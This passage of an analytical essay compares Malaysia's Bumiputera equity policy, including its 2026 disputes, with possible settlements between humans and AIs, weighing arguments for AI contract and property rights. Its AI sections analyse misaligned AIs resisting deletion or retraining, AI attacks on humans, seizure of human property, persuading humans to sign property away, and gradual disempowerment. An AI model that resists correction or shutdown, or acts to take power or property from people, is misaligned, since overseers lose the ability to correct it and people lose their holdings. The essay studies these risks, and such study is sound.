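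In 2015 the government changed the goal to 30 per cent ownership "with effective control", but did not explain what this meant. One official paper put Bumiputera-controlled companies at 17 per cent of the stock market's value in 2014, so by that measure the goal was again far off. Both sides in the dispute tend to assume that reaching 30 per cent would end the preferences, though nothing in the original policy required this. So people who want to keep the preferences have a reason to favour methods of measurement that give a low share, and their opponents have a reason to favour methods that give a higher one.

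### The events of 2026

In September 2026 a dispute over tuition centres showed how hard it still was to remove a single ownership rule. MalaysiaGazette's *Isu Ekuiti Bumiputera Di Pusat Tuisyen* (2026) reports that the Education Ministry planned to ask the cabinet to review who could own such centres. On 21 September the ministry announced a broader change, removing the 30 per cent Bumiputera ownership requirement for private limited companies that ran private education institutions under it. The Straits Times' *Malaysia removes bumiputera equity requirement for some private education institutions* (2026) reports that the ministry had agreed this with the trade ministry and wanted education to be open to everyone who could contribute.

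The trade ministry replied the next day that ownership policy was the Economy Ministry's responsibility (The Star, *Bumiputra equity policy under Economy Ministry's purview, Miti clarifies*, 2026). Perkasa demanded that the government keep the requirement (Mohd Zaini Samsu Hadi, *Perkasa desak syarat ekuiti Bumiputera 30% dikekalkan*, 2026). Junz Wong, a Sabah state assemblyman, welcomed the change but asked the ministry for long-term certainty (The Borneo Post, *Provide long-term clarity on 30 pct Bumiputera equity rule*, 2026).

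He had reason to ask. The Star's *Bumiputera equity requirement for private education should be referred to Cabinet* (2026) reports that on 24 September the economy minister, Akmal Nasrullah Mohd Nasir, said any decision to remove the requirement had to go through the cabinet, because it came from a collective government decision of 2009. The cabinet does not seem to have announced a decision by early December, so a school owner still could not be sure which minister was right.

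The dispute also revived an old complaint about partners who lend only their names. In October Ibrahim Sani, the former head of a government agency, asked what studies showed that the 30 per cent rule had helped Bumiputera, in education or elsewhere. He warned that the rule could produce "participation in name only" (Aiman Nur Suria Kamaruzaman, 2026, *No study shows 30pct equity rule helps bumiputera, says ex-govt agency chief*).

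Another rule had meanwhile become stricter and then looser again. In November 2025 the Economy Ministry raised the required Bumiputera ownership from 30 to 50 per cent for companies that bought non-residential properties worth at least 20 million ringgit from state-linked companies. According to Conventus Law, a legal publication, the ministry applied the new requirement to applications it received from 17 December, even if the buyer had signed the contract earlier. The published guidelines still gave the figure as 30 per cent, so a buyer who relied on them could sign a contract and then fail to meet the new requirement.

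Lim Guan Eng, a former finance minister from the Democratic Action Party (DAP), which was by then part of the government, attacked the rule in May, saying it had upset the governing coalition's supporters. On 20 October Akmal told parliament that the threshold was back at 30 per cent after a review that included consultation, according to Malaysiakini's *Govt reverses 50pct bumi equity rule* (2026).

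The government will also review its 2035 target for Bumiputera companies to produce 31 per cent of national output at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Star's *Target for Bumiputera contributions to GDP to reach 31% by 2035* (2026). This target measures output rather than share ownership. Malinda Abdul Malik (2026), in *Ekuiti Bumiputera IPS*, quotes Akmal as saying that the plan should strengthen Bumiputera without unwanted effects on the wider economy. His statement could support a lower target or a later date, but he has not announced either.

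### Why nobody could enforce an end

The simplest explanation for why the preferences survived is that most voters belong to the group that receives them. Bumiputera make up about 70 per cent of citizens. In a 2010 survey by the Merdeka Center, a Malaysian pollster, 73 per cent of Malays agreed that Malays and other Bumiputera needed all the help they could get, so programmes like the NEP were welcome.

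Many writers instead blame politically connected businesspeople who profit from contracts and cheap shares. Lee thinks this leaves out the far larger number of ordinary families who gain from university places, government jobs and small loans. He argues that the programmes give Bumiputera opportunities without doing enough to make them competitive, so many still feel unready to manage without help. If he is right, preferences may last longer when they fail to make people competitive. The poll shows how broad the support is, but not whether ministers listen more to voters or to well-connected businesspeople.

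Changes of government have tested the idea that one party was to blame for the policy's survival. UMNO lost power for the first time in 2018, to a coalition whose parties had promised help based on need. In 2019 the new cabinet kept a 90 per cent Bumiputera quota in the state's pre-university science programme (Malay Mail, 2019) but raised the intake from 25,000 to 40,000 students. Places for non-Bumiputera students rose from 2,500 to 4,000, still a tenth of the total.

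Anwar Ibrahim had been the leading advocate of help based on need before he became prime minister in 2022. In April 2026 he said the 90 per cent quota would stay, according to The Star's *Anwar* (2026). The next month he answered claims that his government neglected Malays by saying it had pursued the Bumiputera agenda more strongly, according to The Vibes' *Anwar defends Bumiputera agenda as 'bolder' under MADANI Govt, rejecting elitism claims* (2026).

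Even a deal that left everyone better off would be hard to make. Suppose that each year a preference is worth 1 ringgit to each of 70 people and costs each of the other 30 people 3 ringgit. Ending it would save the minority 90 ringgit a year and cost the majority 70. If the minority paid the majority 75 ringgit a year to end it, both groups would gain. But the majority could take the first payment and then vote the preference back in, so the minority has little reason to pay. Chinese business owners faced the same commitment problem in 1971.

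A court could enforce such a deal between two companies, but the NEP's dates appeared in government plans, which parliament and ministers could replace. The constitution permits ethnic preference without setting an end date, and the sedition law makes it risky to campaign against the constitutional article behind the preferences. The Tunku's oral promise to review Malay special rights had failed for similar reasons.

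### Whether the demands grew

Some people wanted more than the original policy. In 1976 Gerakan reported a feeling among businesspeople that some officials wanted every company to reach 30 per cent within five years. That year's plan instead promised that individual enterprises would not face "compulsory divestment", the forced sale of their existing shares. In 1989, participants in the debate over the NEP's successor discussed raising the 30 per cent target closer to the Bumiputera share of the population. The government did not adopt the idea, even though the wording "at least 30%" allowed it.

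Most requirements on private owners have loosened since then. The government exempted small manufacturers in 1977, relaxed its rules further after 1986 and eased many of the remaining ones in 2009. It did not seize Chinese businesses in five decades, although Bumiputera ownership stayed below the official target throughout. This is good evidence against the fear that a majority granted one concession will keep demanding more until nothing is left.

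The loosening was uneven, and pressure from investors probably explains much of the pattern. Investors can't sue the government for breaking a promise about ownership, but they can stop building factories, and the government twice eased its rules after investment fell. University quotas have lasted, and investors have little reason to fight them because they don't threaten investors' property. The government also helps Bumiputera in ways that take nothing directly from private owners. Its 2026 budget gave a state investment company 105 million ringgit to raise Bumiputera ownership in high-technology industries, according to Malay Mail (2025).

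The 50 per cent rule shows that demands can still rise, since a ministry increased the requirement by two thirds without publishing an amendment. But the rule applied to companies that wanted to buy from state-linked firms, and it took no shares from anyone who stayed out of such deals. The government withdrew it within a year, possibly in part because of complaints from a party with mainly Chinese support whose seats helped keep the government in office. That possibility gives the bargain view more support than it had in the 1970s.

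For a business owner, the missed deadline mattered less than the size of the demands. Suppose the policy takes a tenth of a business's steady income each year, and the owner discounts future income at 5 per cent a year. Twenty years of the policy would cost about 6 per cent of what the business is worth, and a permanent policy would cost 10 per cent. Permanently taking a fifth of the income would cost 20 per cent. But the deadline could matter a great deal to a Chinese student born in 1975, because she would apply to university a few years after 1990, when the quotas were still in force.

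## The case that humans and AIs could strike a comparable deal

Humans and AIs might one day reach a settlement like Malaysia's, in which the stronger side claims a share of new wealth and leaves most existing property alone. Two recent arguments about AI safety lead to a similar conclusion, one based on trade between humans and AIs and the other on AIs' fear for their own property. Neither draws on Malaysia, so the parallels with the NEP are exploratory.

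### Who plays which part

Humans could be on either side of the comparison. They may come to resemble Chinese Malaysians in 1971, who owned far more than the majority but could not have stopped the majority from seizing their businesses. AIs would then be in the majority's position, and humans would have to hope that AIs took only part of any new wealth.

Humans could also resemble the Malay leaders, in that they control the government, the courts and the army while AIs and the companies behind them produce a growing part of the country's wealth. The government has to decide how much of that wealth it can claim without damaging production.

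Humans today are more like the Malay leaders, because AIs own nothing and the law treats them as company property. Humans may later be more like Chinese Malaysians, if AIs become much more capable and act on their own behalf. Malaysia never went through such a reversal, since Malay-led governments held power from independence onwards. Humans would have to set the terms while they were still strong, then rely on AIs to honour those terms after that changed.

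### Public stakes in AI companies

In 2026 American politicians proposed that the state claim a share of what AI produces. President Trump said in June that the federal government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund". Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, cites a Financial Times report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested giving US public funds a 5 per cent stake in each leading AI company. Senator Bernie Sanders wants 50 per cent, worth about 7 trillion dollars according to Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*. None of these plans seems to have become law.

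If a company gives away 5 per cent of its shares, its existing owners lose 5 per cent of the value of their holdings. Under the NEP, the owners of a firm that issued 30 per cent of its shares at half price lost 15 per cent. If the American government took 50 per cent and paid nothing, the owners would lose half, and a compulsory transfer on those terms would be expropriation.

Wilkins and Tucker argue for public equity stakes because they bring "civic dividends" (*How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, 2026). Kimball objects that Sanders's plan would give the government major control over AI companies and a reason never to let them fail (*Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, 2026). Malaysia's loss-making state enterprises and company bailouts support this worry.

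AI companies may have their own reasons to want the state as a shareholder. Zuckerman suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that Anthropic and OpenAI may want insurance against regulation, competition from China and their difficulty in making a profit. Some large Chinese companies in Malaysia made a similar choice when they accepted the ownership guidelines.

Human shareholders would pay for these stakes, so for now the proposals only move wealth between humans. They could still matter if AIs later did nearly all the work. People without property would then have no income, even if AIs carefully respected property rights. A public fund could pay them an income, and unlike Malaysia's unit trust, it could include people with no savings to invest.

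### Why both sides might attack

The argument from trade comes from Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher. Their paper *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) considers misaligned AIs, which pursue goals their makers did not want. These AIs can plan and predict what humans will do. They have some chance of winning a conflict with humans, but fighting would be risky and even a win would bring serious losses.

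Under present law, humans and AIs each have a reason to act against the other. A company gains by replacing an AI that shares 40 per cent of its goals with one that shares 80 per cent. The old AI can't pursue its goals once the company deletes or retrains it, so it has a reason to resist, and the state would probably then help the company. Threatening the AI with punishment would do little to deter it, because it already expects the company to shut it down.

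Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which humans and AIs each choose to attack or ignore the other. A human attack means shutting AIs down, retraining them or controlling them completely. An AI attack means anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their own goals.

| | AIs ignore humans | AIs attack humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans ignore AIs | 3,000 each | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 |
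| Humans attack AIs | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 | 1,000 each |

Attacking raises humans' payoff from 3,000 to 5,000 if AIs leave them alone, and from 0 to 1,000 if AIs attack. The same is true for AIs, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are invented, but any others ranked in the same order would give the same result.

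Both sides would gain from a contract not to attack, but nobody could enforce it. A successful attack would eliminate either the human courts or the AIs that could sue in them. Chinese owners faced a milder commitment problem in 1971, since they could expect to survive a broken promise and respond by investing less.

A simple right not to be deleted would not reliably help either. In one version of the game, such a law leads humans to exploit AIs instead of destroying them, which gives humans 3,500 and AIs 1,500. AIs then prefer obeying to fighting, which would give them 1,000. But the right reduces humans' own gains, so AIs have reason to doubt that humans will keep honouring it. The result also depends on the exact payoffs. If attacking a peaceful opponent yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, no split works, because AIs need more than 1,000 to obey and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting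 AIs to leaving them alone.

### How small contracts could change the game

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs private law rights, the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Companies already have these rights. An AI could then agree to design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. Courts can enforce a bargain of this size, as they do between people who don't trust each other.

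In their model, each bargain that both sides keep is worth 3 to each side, far less than the 5,000 a side could get by attacking. But an attack ends all trade, while bargains can continue for as long as both sides survive. After 1,667 bargains, each side has earned 5,001, more than an attack would have brought it.

The paper's appendix uses smaller numbers. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 10, mutual attack gives each side 2, and a kept contract gives each side 4. Trade therefore gives each side 8 after two rounds and 12 after three, passing the 10 from attacking in the third round. Choosing between attack and trade resembles choosing between seizing a minority's businesses and taxing them.

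Oddly, the model gives a player who attacks 5,000 in total, whatever it has already earned from trade. An AI that had traded for years would more likely keep those earnings and add the proceeds of the attack. Only future trade would then give it a reason to hold back. To keep the peace, each side would have to expect about 1,667 further bargains at every point. There also couldn't be a known last bargain, because each side would gain by attacking just before it.

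Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and write that, if it were included, cooperation would generally just need more bargains. This is true only if the discount is small. If each bargain counts for 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000. Trade would therefore have to be frequent as well as lasting. Salib and Goldstein expect AI contract rights to make billions of agreements possible, so trade may easily be frequent enough.

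Even when trade would leave both sides better off, they may still attack each other. A player who expects an attack expects to get 0 by trading and 1,000 by attacking, so it should attack too. Suppose a player thinks the other side will trade with probability *p*, and expects *n* bargains if both trade. Trading is worth 3*n* × *p*, and attacking is worth 5,000 × *p* + 1,000 × (1 − *p*). The table shows how high *p* must be for trading to be better.

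| Bargains expected | Value of trade if both sides trade | Confidence needed that the other side will trade (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9 |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50 |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 4 |

At the threshold of 1,667 future bargains, a player would have to be almost certain that the other wouldn't attack, but with ten thousand bargains ahead, it could trade even with an opponent it thought would probably attack.

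The law could make each side more confident. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, while humans could still keep everything an AI produced. Giving up part of those gains would show that humans meant to trade. Salib and Goldstein would refuse AIs some other rights, including rights to copy or improve themselves and to keep their activities private, because these could make AIs much stronger or hide how strong they were. They take no firm view on whether AIs should vote. AIs would then own property and trade under a government that humans controlled, much as Chinese Malaysians did under UMNO.

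Salib and Goldstein cite a study by Saumitra Jha as evidence that trade can keep the peace. Jha found less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other. In an experiment by Jha and Moses Shayo, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These results make that claim more credible, but the groups involved had roughly equal abilities. Trade also failed to protect Chinese shops in Jakarta in 1998.

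### What humans could still sell

The argument holds only if humans have something AIs want. At first humans have plenty, because they own the computers, land and power stations. But AIs could eventually buy most of what they wanted, and after that the peace would depend on AIs still wanting human work.

AIs might still hire humans for tasks that AIs do better. Suppose a lawyer earns 1,000 dollars an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant needs an hour and charges 300 dollars. Doing the return herself would cost the lawyer 500 dollars in lost fees, so she hires the accountant. Economists say the accountant has a comparative advantage in tax returns because he gives up less to do them.

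The lawyer is short of time, but AIs can copy themselves, so they would more likely be short of computer chips or energy. If chips are scarce, an AI might pay humans to maintain its machines and save its chips for more valuable work, because humans don't need advanced chips to live. But humans do need energy, so if energy is scarce, an AI that can do every job with less energy than a human gains nothing by hiring them. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade would not protect humans in that case, or against an AI strong enough to win a conflict with almost no losses.

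This is close to the view that mutual dependence protected Chinese business, though in Malaysia the majority needed the minority's skill and credit because it had less of both.

Humans and AIs could both prefer peace to war even if they divided resources unequally. In an example that Salib and Goldstein adapt from the economist Christopher Blattman, each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war that destroys 20 per cent of all resources. Each can therefore expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more than that.

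The same calculation gives a worse result for humans if AIs are stronger. If AIs have a 90 per cent chance of winning a war, they can expect to get 72 per cent of all resources from it, and humans can expect 8 per cent. Any deal that leaves humans with between 8 and 28 per cent is then better for both sides than fighting, but humans own nearly everything today, so they would have to accept a much smaller share.

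Growth could make this easier to accept, as it did in Malaysia. If the human share of wealth fell from 100 to 20 per cent, total wealth would have to grow fivefold for human holdings not to shrink. That would take about 25 years at 6.7 per cent a year, the average growth rate of Malaysia's economy under the NEP. Humans could keep what they had while AIs acquired most of the new wealth. But AIs would have to be willing to wait, and the aggregate figures would not show which people had owned nothing to begin with.

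### AIs that fear being next

*The case for AI property rights*, by Guive Assadi, chief of staff at a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories (Mechanize), drops the assumption that AIs will want human labour. Assadi argues that humans could live entirely on income from their property, and that AIs would leave that property alone because they would own property too. An AI that helped take everything from humans would have to worry that stronger AIs might do the same to it. Even an AI that was safe from this would lose, because others would work and invest less if they expected someone to take the results.

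Assadi's main illustration is Alaska, whose private and state-owned wealth totals roughly a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a war against them. He accepts that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks they hold back mainly because seizing everything Alaskans own would destroy trust in property everywhere.

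The Alaska example is limited evidence, because the other states have little to gain. A trillion dollars split among Americans outside Alaska is about 3,000 dollars each, too little to justify a civil war. AIs would be far more tempted, because humans own nearly all property today. That temptation might shrink with time, though. Assadi expects AIs to earn more than humans, invest their wages and end up with most of the world's wealth whatever humans do. If human wealth doubled while the total grew a hundredfold, humans would own about 2 per cent, and seizing it would add little to what AIs already had.

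Soviet Russia is a real example of confiscation followed by economic collapse. In 1918 the Bolsheviks began to take over industry without compensation and to seize grain from peasants. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi says industrial output fell by 80 per cent, the grain harvest by 40 per cent and the population of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60 per cent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation explains only part of the collapse.

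The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, doubted that AIs would see themselves in the same position as humans. He argued that AIs could agree to take property only from those who did no useful work, which would leave useful AIs safe. Assadi answered that AIs will keep improving, so each generation will eventually become as useless as humans and will still own what it has saved. An AI that accepted this rule would therefore risk losing its own property later.

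He then considered a group of AIs so advanced that nothing could replace them. Suppose they do 60 per cent of the work and weaker AIs do the rest. If the advanced AIs took human property, the weaker AIs might refuse to work for the same pay, because they would expect their own property to be taken next. The advanced AIs would probably survive this, but higher labour costs could outweigh what they had gained from humans.

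Malaysia's experience with oil fits part of this argument. The law on management shares alarmed foreign investors outside the oil industry too, and the government backed down.

Assadi adds that property rights would give companies a stronger reason to make AIs safe. An AI with a right to wages could keep them, so a company could recover its costs only by training an AI that wanted to pay it back. As a compromise, he suggests the company could hold a share in part, but not all, of the AI's earnings. This resembles the NEP's share requirements, with humans as the group that receives part of what others produce.

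His argument depends on AIs developing gradually and in many varieties, so that they spend years earning money and owning property under human law. A single AI that far surpassed all others would have no stronger AI to fear. In the essay, he puts the chance of AI software improving itself at explosive speed at 5 to 10 per cent.

On the podcast he also estimated the risk of human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10 per cent if AIs have property rights, and "maybe" twice that if they don't. He said that much of the remaining risk came from the possibility of one AI suddenly becoming dominant, which property rights could not prevent. These are rough guesses made in conversation, but they imply that a leading advocate of AI property rights expects such rights to remove only about half of the danger.

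### Jefferson's semi-coerced sale

Assadi's closest example to the NEP comes from American history, though he says he is no expert on it. Thomas Jefferson, president from 1801 to 1809, wanted Indian nations to give up hunting and take up modern farming. Assadi estimates that they would then have needed perhaps a tenth of their land. The United States would offer tools and training in exchange for most of the rest, and recognise their borders around what they kept. He calls this a "semi-coerced sale" because the Indians could bargain a little but could not really refuse.

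Suppose a nation hunts on 100 square miles but could feed itself on 10 with ploughs. The government takes the other 90, worth 900 dollars to settlers, and gives the nation tools and lessons worth 50 dollars. The nation eats as well as before, but it has received less than 6 per cent of what the land was worth to the settlers.

Razak's promise that no group would lose was similarly ambiguous, because it did not cover what Chinese owners might have gained without the policy. They still got much better terms than Jefferson offered, since their total holdings grew.

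Jefferson's policy was harsher than Assadi's summary suggests. In an 1803 letter to William Henry Harrison, governor of the Indiana Territory, Jefferson wrote that he would be glad to see influential Indians run into debt, because they would then give up land to pay it. His government had also promised Georgia in 1802 that it would extinguish Indian land claims there as soon as it could do so peacefully and on reasonable terms.

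The Cherokees did much of what Jefferson had asked, taking up modern farming and adopting a government modelled partly on the American one. White settlers moved onto their land anyway. Andrew Jackson, who became president in 1829, did not hold the settlers back and pressed to move the eastern Native nations beyond the Mississippi. The Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee territory, but Georgia ignored the ruling. In 1838 the army forced most of the remaining Cherokees to leave for what is now Oklahoma, and several thousand died.

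Assadi thinks removal was a mistake even from a selfish government's point of view. He argues that nations further west saw what had happened to the Cherokees and had less reason to trust American treaties, which made later wars longer and more expensive. This is plausible, but he doesn't estimate the cost. The United States won those wars and kept the land, so removal may still have made its settlers richer.

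Neither Jefferson nor Razak could bind his successors, but Razak's successors mostly kept to limits like his, while Jackson abandoned the treaties with the Cherokees. The comparison suggests that Malaysia's limits lasted partly because Chinese Malaysians could vote, emigrate and withhold investment. The Cherokees had no votes in American elections, and settlers wanted their land more than their trade. The American government was also unwilling to restrain its own citizens.

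For humans, a deal like Jefferson's would mean giving up most of the world's resources on terms that AIs largely set, and keeping enough to live well. It would last only if AIs stopped one another from taking the rest. Assadi suggests on the podcast that they might do so to protect property in general. If humans instead deny AIs all rights, he thinks a war may eventually follow, after which humans could end up like the Cherokees, with less than they were owed but still something.

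## The case that Malaysia's conditions would not hold with AIs

Sceptics doubt that AIs would leave humans even the small share that a deal like Jefferson's would give them. Malaysia's government held back partly because it needed investment, skills and sometimes votes that Chinese Malaysians could withhold. Humans who lived off their property while AIs did all the work might have nothing comparable to bargain with.

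### Owners who produce nothing

Assadi expects AIs to protect idle owners because each AI will one day be idle itself. This argument fails if AIs can stay useful forever. Filan suggested on AXRP that developers could design AIs to be easy to upgrade. Assadi answered that humans might get upgrades too, perhaps as digital copies of their brains, but Filan thought this would be harder because brains did not evolve to be upgraded. AIs might also stay useful because engineers run out of improvements to make. Assadi replied that fashions would still change, so the AIs best at creating one craze for twelve-year-olds might not be the best at creating the next. But a change of fashion is unlikely to make an AI obsolete if it can quickly learn a new trade.

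Filan also pointed out that copying makes seizure more tempting, because a strong AI could run copies of itself on a weaker AI's computers. The other 49 states could not fill Alaska with copies of themselves if they conquered it. Assadi answered that computers are easier to break than land, so weak AIs that expected an attack could threaten to destroy their own data centre. He added that the economy may always need small, cheap models for repetitive work, and whoever destroyed them would have to build more. These replies apply better to weak AIs than to humans, because much of human wealth is in land and minerals that would survive an attack.

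Humans' treatment of animals is a harder case for Assadi. If fear of being next restrained the strong, people who expect powerful AIs should hesitate to kill pigs, yet Filan's impression is that most people who work on AI risk still eat meat. Assadi replied that humans, unlike animals, can understand offers and keep bargains. He compared humans to a man selling ice cream on a beach, who could never understand Amazon's legal and software systems but still keeps his cart. However, police and courts that Amazon doesn't control also protect the seller, and humans would need similar protection.

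Filan also worried about a chain reaction, in which one AI taking some human property would give the others less reason to hold back. If each AI independently had a 0.5 per cent chance of starting this, the chance that at least one would do so is 39 per cent with 100 AIs and 92 per cent with 500. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but thought AIs might police one another.

Experiments could test part of this disagreement now. Researchers could give AI agents property in a long-running simulated market, gradually add stronger agents, and let the working agents vote on whether to take the idle agents' savings. If working agents regularly refused because they expected to be idle later, that would support Assadi's argument. However, the agents might behave differently if they knew the property was not real.

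### Property law for AIs alone

AIs could respect one another's property without respecting humans' property. The essay *on owning galaxies* argues that they might agree on rules among themselves, and that humans would not be parties to the agreement. The American South worked like this before 1865. Courts reliably enforced contracts and land titles among white owners, while the law treated most Black people as property. A white planter had no reason to fear being enslaved next, because everyone could see that he was white. It would be at least as easy to tell humans from AIs.

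Assadi doubts that AIs would unite against humans. He expects there to be many kinds of AI, working in organisations that also include humans, and he argues that most of the ways to divide the world into groups never lead to war. He thinks AIs are most likely to revolt against humans if humans deny rights to all AIs, since that would give them a common cause.

To show that persecution spreads, he cites Martin Niemöller, a German pastor who supported Hitler but turned against the regime when it targeted Christians of Jewish ancestry. But Nazi Germany's economic record is less helpful to his case. In the 1930s the regime forced Jewish owners to sell their businesses for a fraction of their value, then took most of the proceeds. Other German owners kept investing, and output grew quickly, largely because of rearmament. Uganda's economy, by contrast, shrank after the country expelled its Asian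 residents.

Each minority was about 1 per cent of the population. The Ugandan Asians ran much of the country's trade, and the new owners often could not run the shops and factories they received. Germany had plenty of other managers who could take over. Both countries changed in many other ways, but the comparison suggests that seizure does more damage by removing the owners' work than by frightening other owners. This supports the sceptics, because idle humans do no work that AIs would lose by taking their property.

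According to *on owning galaxies*, a much smarter AI might not need to break the law, because it could persuade humans to sign their property away. The law could make this harder. Courts already refuse to enforce many contracts with children. In 1913 the British authorities in Malaya barred Malays from selling land in reserved areas to non-Malays, partly because they feared that Malay farmers would lose all their land. Similar rules could forbid humans to sell their last shares or homes to AIs. But such rules lower the price an owner can get, and somebody has to enforce them.

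Supporters of AI property rights want AIs and humans to depend on the same legal system. *Against Coercion* (2026) would give an AI ownership of its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) and of the computers it needs to exist, so that a violent takeover would be a wasteful way to secure them. Another essay, *give ais a stake in the future*, argues that humanity's whole stake depends on today's laws and contracts surviving, so AIs need a reason to keep them. These arguments explain why AIs might want property law, but not why they would keep humans in it once they could rewrite it.

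The risk to humans depends partly on where AIs hold their wealth. If AIs mostly own shares in the same companies as human savers, through the same registers and courts, they could not easily cancel the human holdings without casting doubt on their own. They could leave humans out and lose little if they instead traded through separate ledgers and settled disputes among themselves.

### Why owning capital may not be enough

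Owning capital may not keep humans in charge, even if AIs never take anything from them. In Britain before the Industrial Revolution, a small class of landowners owned most of the capital and controlled parliament. They were well placed to buy the factories and railways of the next century, and some invested in canals and mines. Yet industrialists and financiers overtook them within about 150 years, mostly without violence.

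Humans could lose ground for similar reasons. In a period of fast change, much of the new wealth comes from new firms, and outsiders often can't buy shares in them until they are large. Shareholders also know less about a business than its managers do, and AI managers might be much harder to supervise than human ones.

A small difference in returns can then become a large difference in ownership. Suppose humans own 99 per cent of all wealth and AIs own 1 per cent. After spending, human wealth grows by 5 per cent a year and AI wealth by 15 per cent. AIs own half of all wealth after about 51 years and 99 per cent after about 101. By then human wealth has grown to about 138 times its starting level.

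*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes "relative disempowerment", in which people stay rich but have less and less say in what the economy produces. Eventually, almost all of its output serves the AIs' own operations.

This resembles what happened to foreign shareholders under the NEP, whose holdings grew while their share fell, and it is not confiscation. British landowners mostly kept their estates too, and their descendants still own a large part of the English countryside. But they had lost much of their political power, which made it easier for parliament to tax inherited estates at rising rates from 1894, and many families had to sell land to pay.

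Ownership records could show whether humans are following the same path. It would be a warning sign if pension funds could not buy into the fastest-growing AI-run firms, or if shareholders could no longer dismiss the AIs managing their companies.

### How much human work AIs can already do

The case for trade between humans and AIs depends on human work keeping some value. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, measures how far AIs can replace humans in freelance computer work. AI agents attempt real projects that professionals were paid to do, and the index counts how often the result is at least as good as the professional's.

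| Date | Best published score (per cent of projects) |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5 |
| July 2026 | about 16 |
| November 2026 | 41.3 |

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the July figure as 15.8 per cent, and the newsletter Import AI (2026) gives it as 16.1. The latest figure is for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Two other leading models scored about 21 per cent.

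The index leaves out physical work and most jobs that require inside knowledge of an organisation. Hong tested six models on real tasks at the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). So AIs still need humans in late 2026. But the best score on the index rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months, so basing a permanent settlement on the tasks that still need humans would be unwise.

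Supporters of trade reply that humans could still have a comparative advantage. Salib and Goldstein add that more capable AIs would lose more by spending chips on minor tasks, so they might gain more from hiring humans. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who is less hopeful. He agrees that comparative advantage will keep humans relevant in the short term, but expects that AI will eventually become so effective and cheap that this "will no longer apply".

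Wages could show who is right. In occupations where AIs already do better work, humans probably have a comparative advantage if pay holds up, and probably don't if it falls towards the cost of running an AI. It also matters whether chips or energy will limit AI growth.

### Malaysia's conditions compared with those for AIs

The table compares the conditions that helped to restrain Malaysia's majority with those that humans might face among stronger AIs.

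| Condition | Malaysia | Humans among stronger AIs | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual need | The state needed Chinese investment, skill and credit | Strong now, probably weak later | Wages in work that AIs do better |
| Growth to share | Output grew by 6.7 per cent a year | Probably stronger, except for land and energy | Prices of land and energy compared with human incomes |
| A third party to bear the cost | Foreigners sold many of their companies | Mostly missing | Whether AIs expand onto unused land or into space |
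| Shared government | Chinese Malaysians could vote but had no reliable veto | Humans have all the votes now, but might not keep control | Whether officials can overrule AIs and enforce the decision |
| Ability to leave | People and money could go abroad | Mostly missing, though humans could threaten damage | Whether a shutdown system works in realistic tests |
| Minority size | About a third of the population, later a quarter | Possibly far below 1 per cent | How many AIs act on their own behalf |
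| Speed of change | Twenty years, with time to correct mistakes | Possibly much faster | How quickly AIs move from needing humans to not needing them |

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) applies the argument from mutual dependence to a very powerful AI that relies on human output. In its example, the AI needs zinc that humans produce, and it doesn't steal from them because they could stop producing it. The paper accepts that this might leave humans in something like slavery, with an owner that kept them healthy because they were productive. It also argues that an AI that needed nothing from humans would have little reason to steal. That holds for goods humans produce, but it overlooks the land and energy they use, which the AI might still want.

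**Growth to share.** This is the condition most likely to hold, because AIs could produce much faster growth than Malaysia had. But the supply of land can't be expanded the way Malaysia could expand the supply of company shares. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that a human economy and an AI economy on one planet may come into conflict over energy, land and minerals. Suppose a household earns 100 and spends 10 on energy. If its income triples and energy costs ten times as much, it spends 100 of its 300 on energy and is still better off. If energy costs thirty times as much, the same amount of energy takes its whole income, so people could become unable to heat their homes even as their wealth grew on paper.

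**A third party to buy from.** Malaysia could buy out British shareholders, but AIs would have no comparable outsiders to buy from because humans own nearly everything. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* mentions that the AI economy could operate entirely in space, which would give AIs resources that nobody uses. But Guthrie's estates were already producing rubber and palm oil when Malaysia bought them, whereas AIs would have to build everything in space first, probably with materials and energy from Earth.

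**Shared government.** For now humans are in a stronger position than the MCA ever was, since they hold every vote and every public office. *How to Count AIs* (2026) relies on this to defend a proposal for companies through which AIs could act and hold assets. It argues that if AIs came to control much of the economy, humans could still vote, and could still regulate and tax the AIs.

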